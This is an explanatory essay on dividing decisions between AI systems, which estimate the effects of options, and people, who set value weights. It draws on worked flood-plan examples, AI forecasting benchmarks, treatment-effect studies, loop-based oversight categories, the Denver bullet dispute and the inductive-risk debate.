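# Can people keep setting the values when AI evaluates the options?

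## What does it mean for AI to evaluate the options while people set the values?

Decision support is the use of computers to help a person or organisation choose among courses of action. For a long time, computers only stored records and ran the calculations people asked for. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now also search for options nobody had thought of, estimate the effects of each and rank the options, often faster than the person choosing can read the results. A popular proposal for keeping people in charge is to have the AI work out the effects while people decide which effects matter and make the final choice.

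The proposal divides the work of making a decision between AI and people. An option is a course of action open to whoever is deciding. An estimate of effects covers what an option would bring about, good and bad, and how likely each effect is. Value-setting, which is left to people, means deciding what counts as good or bad and how much each thing counts against the others.

The strongest argument for letting AI evaluate the options while people set the values is that people need accurate forecasts whatever they value. A council that wants to keep its residents safe can still fail to protect them from a flood if it misjudges the river. If AI predicts the effects of options better than people do, then people will serve their own values better by using its estimates than by trusting a hunch. But even an accurate forecast doesn't determine what people should want. On this view, people can hand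 over the forecasting without losing anything they should care about, as long as they keep the values and the final choice.

In Schneier on Security's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier defends a version of this view. He argues that if an AI could read a cancer test better than a doctor, anyone would choose the AI at once. In chess, after the computer Deep Blue beat the best human player in the 1990s, a good player paired with a good computer was for a while stronger than either alone, but the computer alone later overtook the pair. Schneier expects the same to happen in fact-based tasks generally. He thinks immigration policy is different because it has no single right answer. "The enduring role for humans lies in making judgments," he writes, especially where values conflict. He imagines people working out the rules while machines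 apply them and return the hard cases to people.

Schneier sorts whole decisions into two categories, but many real decisions do not fit either. For example, a commenter posting as Colin on Schneier on Security pointed out that even with firm evidence that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, a society could still find deaths caused by self-driving cars less acceptable than the ones it has today. In the cancer case, deciding whether to operate requires both a factual judgment about whether the tumour is malignant and a value judgment about whether a few more months of life are worth a hard course of treatment. It makes more sense to divide the labour within each decision, with AI making the estimates and people setting the values.

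Economists have drawn much the same distinction in studying machine learning. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by Ajay Agrawal and his co-authors that much of the economic importance of machine learning lies in lowering the cost of prediction. A decision requires a prediction, a set of actions to choose from and a judgement about payoffs, and cheaper prediction changes the value of that judgement.

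Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, made the idea exact with a physician who must diagnose a patient and then choose a treatment. The diagnosis is right with probability p. With probability α the physician can identify a treatment for the diagnosed disease, a skill the three economists call payoff judgement; otherwise the physician does nothing and the payoff is zero. Leaving aside the cost of the physician's effort, the expected payoff is

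α × [p × (payoff if the diagnosis is right) + (1 − p) × (payoff if it is wrong)]

In an invented example, treating the right disease scores 100 and treating the wrong one scores −50. An AI that raises p from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the bracketed term from 55 to 85. A physician with α = 0.9 gains 27 of those 30 points, while one with α = 0.2 gains only 6. Better prediction helps most when the physician can act on it, which is roughly the result expected from the division of labour.

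However, physicians in the model put in less effort when they have the AI, and the tool makes payoff judgement more valuable only if that effort does not fall too far. The payoffs of 100 and −50 are also set outside the model. Payoff judgement is skill at matching an action to a situation. Nobody in the model has to decide whether a longer life is worth a more painful one, which is the kind of question people must answer when they set values.

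OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this division of work in the company's own laboratory. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) write much of the code and help to run experiments, while people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August 2026 the research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, which fits this division, but these are the company's own figures and they measure volume of text, not influence over the company's decisions. In government the boundary is harder to see. Sanders and Schneier (2026), writing in the Guardian, reported 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the US federal government, 70% more than in the Biden administration's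 final list. They read the list as a massive transfer of decision processes from people to machines.

### Wiener's warning

The worry that people might lose their role in setting the values is much older than these systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people will always be able to correct a machine they have built. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. People may not understand how a machine performs its task until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless.

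An off switch does not solve the problem either. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback about his body's position. An operator may be fully able to stop the machine but not realize until too late that he should. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have halted production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games could win on points but lose the country if the game's rules for victory did not match the country's aims. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

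If people cannot step in after seeing the results, they have to get the values right beforehand, because they cannot start with a rough idea of what matters and improve it along the way.

The same article describes how a simple game-playing machine chooses its move. Its programmers give numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces. The machine totals these for each legal move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to work out which weights would have fitted the games won as against the games lost, then plays on with those weights. Checkers machines of this type could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of work and play. They could find their own weights because the rules of checkers define winning. Most public decisions have no such rule, so somebody has to supply the weights.

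### The arithmetic of a choice

The same arithmetic serves for choices outside games:

score of an option = sum of (value weight × size of effect)

A value weight is a number that represents how much one consideration counts relative to the others. In this division of labour, AI works out how large the effects are and people set the weights.

Suppose a town that floods is comparing three plans. An AI system has scored each plan from 0 to 100 on how safe it would make the residents and how well it would keep the community in place. The council gives safety a weight w between 0 and 1, and community a weight of 1 − w. A plan's overall score is then w × safety + (1 − w) × community.

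| Plan | Safety | Community | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sea wall | 90 | 40 | 65 | **75** | 85 |
| B: river restoration | 60 | 80 | **70** | 66 | 62 |
| C: relocation | 95 | 20 | 57.5 | 72.5 | **87.5** |

River restoration ranks first if w, the weight on safety, is below 0.57, the sea wall if it is between 0.57 and 0.80, and relocation if it is above 0.80. Moving from river restoration to the sea wall gains 30 points of safety but loses 40 points of community, so it is worthwhile only if a point of safety is worth at least 1.33 points of community, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.57. Moving from the sea wall to relocation gains only 5 points of safety and loses 20 points of community, so it is worthwhile only if a point of safety is worth at least 4 points of community, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.80.

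Three councils could accept the same figures and choose three different plans without any of them making a mistake, because the choice here depends on how much weight people give each consideration.

The AI's scores also affect which plan can win. If the AI had scored the sea wall at 83 for safety instead of 90, river restoration or relocation would beat it at every value of the weight w. A seven-point error in one estimate can therefore rule out a plan even though no one on the council has changed their mind about what matters.

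### In, on and over the loop

The council's vote on the flood plan is a decision point, a moment when a named person or group can accept, change or refuse the machine's proposal. Arrangements differ in where they put decision points, and the usual terms for these differences refer to a loop. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person over the loop sets aims and rules and reviews results.

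In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback helps train the model. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) draw on European Union guidance from 2019 and use "human-in-command" for ultimate authority over a system's objectives, which is close to being over the loop. But their example looks much more like being in the loop, because a researcher reviews an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that people invoke the loop to make a system sound safe without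 saying what the human does there.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test, which asks what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if the process could produce no decision without them, and on the loop if it would finish anyway but they could stop or alter it. A small design detail can determine which applies. If the computer acts only once a person approves, that person is in the loop, but if it acts unless they veto within a set time, they are on the loop. The closest equivalent in their scheme to being over the loop is "anticipatory oversight", in which a person sets the limits before the system operates and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. One car can involve all three. The driver confirms each lane change, can overrule the route the car has picked, and can adjust the emergency braking settings in advance, since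 the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct.

In the flood town, the council is in the loop if it must vote on the plan before anyone builds anything. If the machine placed contracts for the top-scoring plan unless a councillor objected within a week, the council would be on the loop, and its silence would count as consent. If the council fixed w at 0.6, let the machine choose and carry out flood works across the district, and looked at the results once a year, it would be over the loop.

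The council sets values differently in each position. A council in the loop never has to state a weight. It can argue about the plans themselves, and a vote for river restoration only implies a weight for safety, which is below 0.57 if the scores are right. A council over the loop has to state its weight before it sees the choices that the weight will settle, which is close to Wiener's case.

The causal test does not measure how well anyone judges. As Baum and Laux note, a mandatory sign-off can block a decision even when signing has become routine, so a councillor who signs without reading is still in the loop.

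### What the claim needs

The division of labour works in the flood town only if the machine's estimates are better than those the council could make without it, and only if the values can be separated from the estimates. If whoever built the community scale gave full marks for saving buildings and none for keeping neighbours together, they had already set some of the values before the council saw a number.

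The councillors also have to understand that a weight of 0.8 on safety means giving up four points of community for one of safety, and they need a view on that trade that doesn't come from the machine's ranking.

They also need a fair set of options. Suppose the AI had found a fourth plan, a lower wall with raised houses, that scored 80 on safety and 70 on community, but had filtered it out before the meeting. That plan would have beaten the other three at every weight from about 0.34 to 0.74, so if the council had set w in that range, however carefully, it would have ended up with a worse plan by its own standard.

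People also need enough time to decide. A council can consider three flood plans in an evening's meeting, but if it received thirty proposals a day, it would have to approve most of them unread or hold up the work.

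## Can AI foresee the effects of options better than people can?

By autumn 2026, the best AI systems could predict events a few weeks or months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. But the division of labour needs AI to predict what each option would cause, which is harder. It would help the flood town's council to know that the river has a 10% chance of flooding next year, but to choose a plan, the council also has to know how much each plan would change that chance and what else it would do to the town. AI has done well in some tests of this harder task and badly in others, and many of the estimates that matter to a decision are never tested.

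### Forecasting events

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that number from the forecast and square the result. A forecast of 80% therefore scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system.

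ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that a model cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

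The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer AI forecasts. The margins of error also overlapped heavily, so the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

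Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the comparison was unfair to people. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, but in 2024 they had worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment also asked whether the leading AI systems did much more than repeat market prices. ForecastBench's prompts include each market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

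*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the accuracy of 527 entries with that of the market, using 423,396 resolved forecasts. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the market price, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. Systems that can search the web should do better than these baselines. But a council deciding whether to relocate its town has no market price to use, because nobody runs a market in how many residents would leave.

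On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people had a clearer lead over AI until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of the platform's analyses, reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three times by a statistically significant margin. The professionals still led individual bots on the platform's leaderboard in May 2026. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants predicted such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict new data centres.

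The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions extend only about four months ahead. AI now seems to forecast as well as strong individual forecasters over periods that short. We don't yet know whether it can beat a good team, or do as well over several years.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A randomised experiment comes closer to the council's problem because it compares what happens with an intervention to what happens without it. The difference between the two average outcomes is called the treatment effect. Several research groups have tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can predict treatment effects without seeing the results.

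In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects they inferred from the simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) enlarged the study in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They found that the correlations stayed high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had probably not just memorised the results. On 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

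Models have also done well outside social science. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* describes a test in which models correctly predicted whether a neuroscience experiment would support its hypothesis 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists.

However, GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the survey experiments by a factor of about two, and human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz. A high correlation shows that a forecaster can tell stronger interventions from weaker ones, but a council also needs to know how large the effects are. Suppose a flood-awareness campaign would bring 8 points of benefit for 10 points of cost. A forecast that doubled the benefit to 16 would make the campaign look worthwhile, even if the forecaster ranked all the campaigns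 correctly.

Newer models seem to predict the sizes of effects more accurately. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all randomised experiments, and compared the models' forecasts with results that came out after each model's training cut-off. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations across 862 questions from 21 papers. On an exam where students' marks have a standard deviation of 15, that would be less than one mark.

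Treatment effects are often small, so a forecaster can get a low error by always predicting something close to zero. Vivalt therefore compared the models with simple rules. Astra's average squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect, and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models also gave a range for each forecast that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Such ranges would help a council see which estimates to distrust. But Vivalt did not ask people the same questions, so the study doesn't show that AI forecasts better than experts. The researchers had also described these experiments unusually well, which may have made them easier to forecast.

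Smaller and older language models did much worse in another test. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three of them to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a study of 11 ways to change people's climate beliefs and behaviour. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple statistical models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the simple models' error. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made these estimates less accurate in eight of nine cases.

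The errors were largest for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). In the data GPT-4o-mini generated, the correlation was 0.39, as if people who agreed with a message would also act on it.

Vivalt used more capable models than Li and Ji did, and asked them for the treatment effect directly, while Li and Ji inferred it from simulated people. Either difference could explain why the results diverge. Either way, a council could not use how lifelike a simulated town looked to judge whether the simulation had predicted the effects of a flood plan correctly.

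### Forecasts about one person

Doctors and public services have to choose for individuals, and even an experiment gives them only part of the information they need. It can show that training helps jobseekers on average by comparing two groups, but it can't show how a particular jobseeker who was trained would have done without training. One response is to predict that missing outcome with a model. Vivalt cites recent work in which the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues did this for participants in workforce training, using "digital twins".

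A model can predict how people will fare and still give misleading advice about how to help them. In an invented example, a job centre trains everyone who is hard to place in work and nobody else.

| Jobseekers | Find work without training | Find work with training | What the centre does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to place | 20% | 30% | Trains all of them |
| Easy to place | 70% | 80% | Trains none of them |

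The centre's records show that 30% of trained people found work, against 70% of untrained people. An AI that learned from those records could correctly predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work under the centre's current policy. But someone who compared its forecasts for trained and untrained people would conclude that training cuts the chance of finding work by 40 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 10. Telling the AI who is hard to place would not fix this, because the records contain no hard-to-place people who went without training. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients.

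### The outcomes nobody sees

If the council builds the sea wall, it will eventually learn how safe the wall made the town, but never how river restoration would have turned out. This makes it much harder to catch AI underrating a plan than overrating one. The council may choose an overrated plan, be disappointed and trust the next forecast less, but it will probably reject an underrated plan and never learn that the forecast was wrong.

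An AI that forecasts events well may still not foresee the effects of an option. Towns with sea walls may flood more often than towns without them, because people build walls where floods are common. A forecaster who knows this could predict floods well across many towns, but a council deciding whether to build a wall wants to know what the wall would do to its own town.

Companies already sell forecasts of this causal kind. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, describes a function that predicts the outcome of each option a customer could choose. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), no studies show how well AI makes causal forecasts by combining many conditional ones (forecasts of what will happen if some condition holds). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional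 questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post expected AI to improve gradually but thought it still trailed the top superforecasters.

Researchers can observe more than one outcome in a simulated world because they can run it more than once. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, did this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a country's system of government, and ran the game forward. On average, each of the nine models they compared forecast the changed game more accurately when the prompt mentioned the change, so the models could predict some of its effects. The average gains were small, between about 0.01 and 0.06. In a separate check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score on questions about a switch to a republic was 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues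 call this part of their work a demonstration, and a game with fixed rules is much simpler than a town.

Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that homes will flood within ten years if the town does nothing. The council builds a wall and no homes flood. Anyone who scores the forecast against what happened gets a Brier score of 0.64, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, even though the forecast may have led the council to prevent the flooding. A forecast can make itself come true, too. If an AI predicts that residents will leave, banks may stop lending on houses there, which may cause residents to leave.

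Rare effects give forecasters too little feedback to learn from. Suppose the true chance of a disastrous flood is 1% a year and an AI puts it at 2%. The AI would then double the expected damage, which could easily change the council's choice. But its expected Brier score would be 0.0100, only slightly worse than the 0.0099 for a forecaster who gave the true chance. Thirty years without a disaster would not be enough to tell which figure is right, since the chance of that is 74% if the yearly risk is 1% and 55% if it is 2%.

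Researchers can collect many bad outcomes quickly in a simulated world, such as the strategy game Freeciv. Lee and colleagues report that in the longest-range Freeciv forecasts, countries' treasuries fell below the forecast's 10% worst-case level about half the time, when they should have done so only 10% of the time. A council that relied on forecasts like these would badly underestimate how often its plans could go wrong.

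### Better estimates, more options, more effects

People who claim that AI evaluates options better than humans do may mean that its estimates are more accurate, that it can examine more options, or that it considers more effects of each option. AI could have any one of these advantages without the others. The accuracy results above come mostly from short-range events and from experiments that researchers had planned in detail, and few decisions resemble either.

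The evidence that AI can outdo people is strongest for the number of options it can evaluate, because that depends mainly on speed and cost. The Hindustan Times reported that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A council that could afford to have people study three plans could have an AI study hundreds.

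But the more options the AI examines, the more likely it is that one ranks first because of an error in its estimate. Suppose every flood plan is really worth 50 points and the AI's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10. With three plans, the highest estimate will be about 58 on average. With a thousand, it will be about 82, and the council will expect far more from the winning plan than it gets. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A wider search can still find a better plan when the plans differ in value, but the council should expect the top score to be too high.

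AI can certainly read more than people can, but it is less clear that it considers more of the effects that matter. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and put the chance at 7% after five minutes. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour.

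Those systems gathered evidence about a question someone had already asked. A council also needs to hear about consequences it hasn't thought to ask about. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, claims in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future. This ability is closer to what a council needs, but ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup don't test it, because the organisers supply the questions.

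### Effects that nobody measures

The studies of experiments also can't test whether AI can foresee effects that nobody thought to look for. Vivalt kept 1,459 of 14,103 possible questions and dropped the rest mostly because they didn't match a reported result. Even the original 14,103 covered only outcomes that somebody had planned to study.

In the flood town, public records might cover house prices and insurance claims but not whether an elderly resident still has neighbours who check on her. An AI that learned from those records could estimate precisely how relocation would affect house prices but leave out the neighbours. The community scale would have the same gap if the people who built it had counted only buildings.

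A defender of AI can reply that people miss these effects too, and there is good evidence that people forecast badly. In a small pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten people who made forecasts about Freeciv did no better than if they had given every possible answer the same probability. Top human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year, as AI forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Vivalt argues that where no experiment exists to guide a decision, AI forecasts only have to improve on human ones.

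It would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that no council meets, but the fact that councils make mistakes would settle the matter only if AI missed nothing that people notice. Telling the Future, which is generally optimistic about AI forecasting, accepts that language models lack the tacit knowledge that people gain by living. Residents may know which families depend on each other, or which road everyone uses when the bridge closes, even if nobody has written it down. An AI may find a risk in a technical report that no resident would read. A council that relies on AI instead of residents may get better estimates of the effects that somebody recorded but stop hearing about the rest. And if many councils rely on the same model, they may all overlook the same effect, whereas councillors in different towns would probably have made different mistakes.

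## Can estimates of effects be kept free of value judgements?

The division of labour works only if AI can estimate the effects of each flood plan accurately and without deciding what the council should care about. People have separated these two questions well enough to settle at least one bitter public dispute. Separating them completely is much harder, because anyone who produces an estimate has to decide what to measure and how much evidence is enough.

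### The Denver bullets

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones because, they said, the old bullets too often left a person who had been shot able to fire back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others answered that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries and should be banned. Both sides turned to ballistics experts for support. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who studied how people make judgements, helped to resolve the dispute and described it in "Science, Values, and Human Judgment" (*Science*, 1976). Dawes (1979) briefly describes their work in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

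Hammond and Adelman thought that by arguing for particular bullets, policymakers were acting as poor ballistics experts and ballistics experts were acting as policymakers. So they asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and got three dimensions: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire) and the probabilities of serious injury and of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension, and a formula combined the ratings using a weight for each dimension. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

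The ratings showed that a bullet could stop people better without injuring them more. Injury depended mostly on how deeply a bullet penetrated, while stopping effectiveness depended mostly on how wide a wound it made on entry. The bullet chosen with the formula had more stopping effectiveness than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the police had asked for. The city council and all the other parties accepted it. Hammond continued to defend this approach. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper he co-wrote in 1992, attributes wasted knowledge and unnecessary disputes to the failure to separate fact from value.

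Part of the Denver result did not depend on weights. The chosen bullet beat the old one on all three dimensions, so anyone who cared about any of them had a reason to switch. Dawes adds that the analysts discarded any bullet if another was better on either stopping effectiveness or harm and no worse on the other measure, which left only eight. Any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

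Choosing among the eight did require weights, and equal weights are not neutral. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost together, so weighting each as much as stopping effectiveness gave harm about twice the influence. If the policymakers had listed a single dimension called "harm", equal weights would have given harm and stopping effectiveness about the same influence.

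Dawes argued that exact weights often matter little. If two considerations are uncorrelated, a score that counts one of them double correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts the other double. But he limited this result to considerations that are not negatively correlated, and the options that reach a council usually involve a trade-off. In the flood town, safety and community correlate at −0.98 across the three plans. Once a machine has discarded every plan that another plan beats on every consideration, any remaining plan that is better on one consideration is worse on another, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

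### How much evidence is enough?

The Denver experts rated bullets on scales, but experts and AI systems also make unqualified statements, such as "this drug is safe" or "the town will flood". Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that nobody can make such a statement without a value judgement. This is now known as the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence.

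Rudner reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

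Douglas, in *Values in Social Science*, distinguishes two roles that values can play in science. In a direct role, a value serves as the reason for a conclusion. The psychologist Cyril Burt was so convinced that people inherit their intelligence that he invented data on separated twins to support this. Douglas rejects the direct role because it replaces investigation with wishful thinking. In an indirect role, values only help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given the harm of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. She considers this role legitimate and unavoidable wherever evidence leaves some uncertainty.

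A short calculation shows how the indirect role works. Suppose the river is rising and the chance of a flood tonight is p. If the town evacuates and no flood comes, it bears the cost of a false alarm, F. If it stays and the flood comes, it bears the cost of a miss, M, which is the extra harm compared with having evacuated. Then

expected cost of evacuating needlessly = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of staying wrongly = p × M

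The town should evacuate when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

A town that counts a missed flood as 19 times as bad as a false alarm should leave when the chance of a flood is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. A town that counts a miss as only four times as bad should leave when the chance is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If both towns accept an estimate of 10%, the first should leave and the second should stay.

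If an AI system reports only "evacuate" or "no significant flood risk", its answer therefore depends on a judgement about how bad an unnecessary night in a sports hall is compared with people being caught in the flood. A report that lists only the "main" effects of each plan also depends on a value judgement, because somebody had to decide how likely or how harmful an effect must be to be included.

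### Leaving the threshold to the council

The AI could avoid this by reporting the 10% and leaving the threshold to the council. Jeffrey (1956) made the same reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them. This approach also lets people with different stakes use the same estimate. For example, a hospital could move its patients because of the 10%, while a golf club beside the same river could use that figure and stay open.

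In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz extended this reply to cases where experts have no trustworthy probability to report. They can still hedge by giving a range or stating an assumption, as in "if the upstream dam holds, the water will stay below the bridge". Betz argued that enough hedging can make a claim as certain as "Africa is larger than Australia". Nobody weighs the consequences of being wrong about something that certain, so an expert can report it without making a value judgement.

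Rudner had already answered the simpler version. He argued that to report a probability of 10% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 10%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. The first step seems doubtful, since a forecaster can be 10% confident of a flood without accepting any further claim about that confidence. But somebody arrived at the 10% by choosing which flood records to use, whether to throw out a doubtful reading and when to stop checking, and they might have chosen differently if missing a flood had seemed worse. Douglas makes a similar point about laboratories, where scientists have to judge whether an experimental run was good enough to keep.

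Hedging can also make an estimate less useful. If an AI put the chance of a flood "between 0% and 100%", it would be right, but nobody could use the estimate. A range of 2% to 30% is more likely to be right than a range of 8% to 12%, but it includes both the 5% and the 20% thresholds, so neither town could use it to decide what to do. Whoever chooses the width of the range has to balance the risk of misleading the council against the risk of giving it an estimate too vague to use.

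A fixed convention would remove much of that discretion. If the council asked for 80% ranges on every estimate, like those in Vivalt's tests, someone would eventually notice when the AI's developers were cautious about one plan and bold about another. Choosing 80% is still a judgement, but the council can make it once and in public.

How much the remaining value judgements matter depends on how strictly we want to keep them out of the estimates. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, describes the ideal of value-free science as avoiding significant moral or political value judgements "as much as possible". By that standard, a council could reasonably accept an AI whose developers had decided how to treat a broken river gauge, but it would have a much stronger objection to one that only labelled plans "safe" or "unsafe".

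The reply from Jeffrey and Betz works less well as the analysis grows. Councillors can read the ranges and assumptions for three plans. But if an AI evaluated hundreds of plans, with dozens of effects each, it would produce thousands of ranges, and the council would need a summary. To write one, the AI would have to decide which ranges are worth mentioning, and that decision again requires thresholds.

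### Words and scales

Values also affect what an estimate measures. Dupré, in *Fact and Value*, imagines psychologists who define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. By that definition, "Sam is a violent little boy" is a factual claim. His parents will still hear it as a criticism, and the definition is useful only because people want to identify behaviour that worries them. The psychologists could avoid offending his parents by reporting that Sam scored 84 on a physical assertiveness scale, but then they would want to know whether 84 was good or bad. Dupré concludes that there is no sharp line between fact and value in the subjects people care about.

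The words "safety" and "community" describe a plan and also praise it, in the way Dupré has in mind. An AI could replace the safety score with estimates of deaths, serious injuries and flooded homes, without calling any plan safe. This would help the councillors see which effects they were trading against each other. A single safety score of 90 combines those effects. If its designers counted ten flooded homes as equal to one serious injury, they made a value judgement that the council cannot undo by changing the weight on safety as a whole.

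The choice of scale can change the winner even when nobody disputes the effects or the stated weight. With safety and community each weighted at 0.5, river restoration beat the sea wall by 70 to 65. Suppose the AI's designers now stretch each column so that the worst plan on the list scores 0 and the best scores 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − worst score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

| Plan | Safety, rescaled | Community, rescaled | Original score at w = 0.5 | Rescaled score at w = 0.5 |
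|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sea wall | 85.7 | 33.3 | 65 | **59.5** |
| B: river restoration | 0 | 100 | **70** | 50 |
| C: relocation | 100 | 0 | 57.5 | 50 |

The sea wall now wins by 59.5 to 50. The original safety scores ran only from 60 to 95, so stretching them to fill the scale made each original point count for more. The community scores ran from 20 to 80, so stretching them increased the effect of each point by less. Equal weights on the new scales match a safety weight of about 0.63 on the old ones. To keep its original trade-off, a council would have to lower its stated weight on safety from 0.5 to about 0.37.

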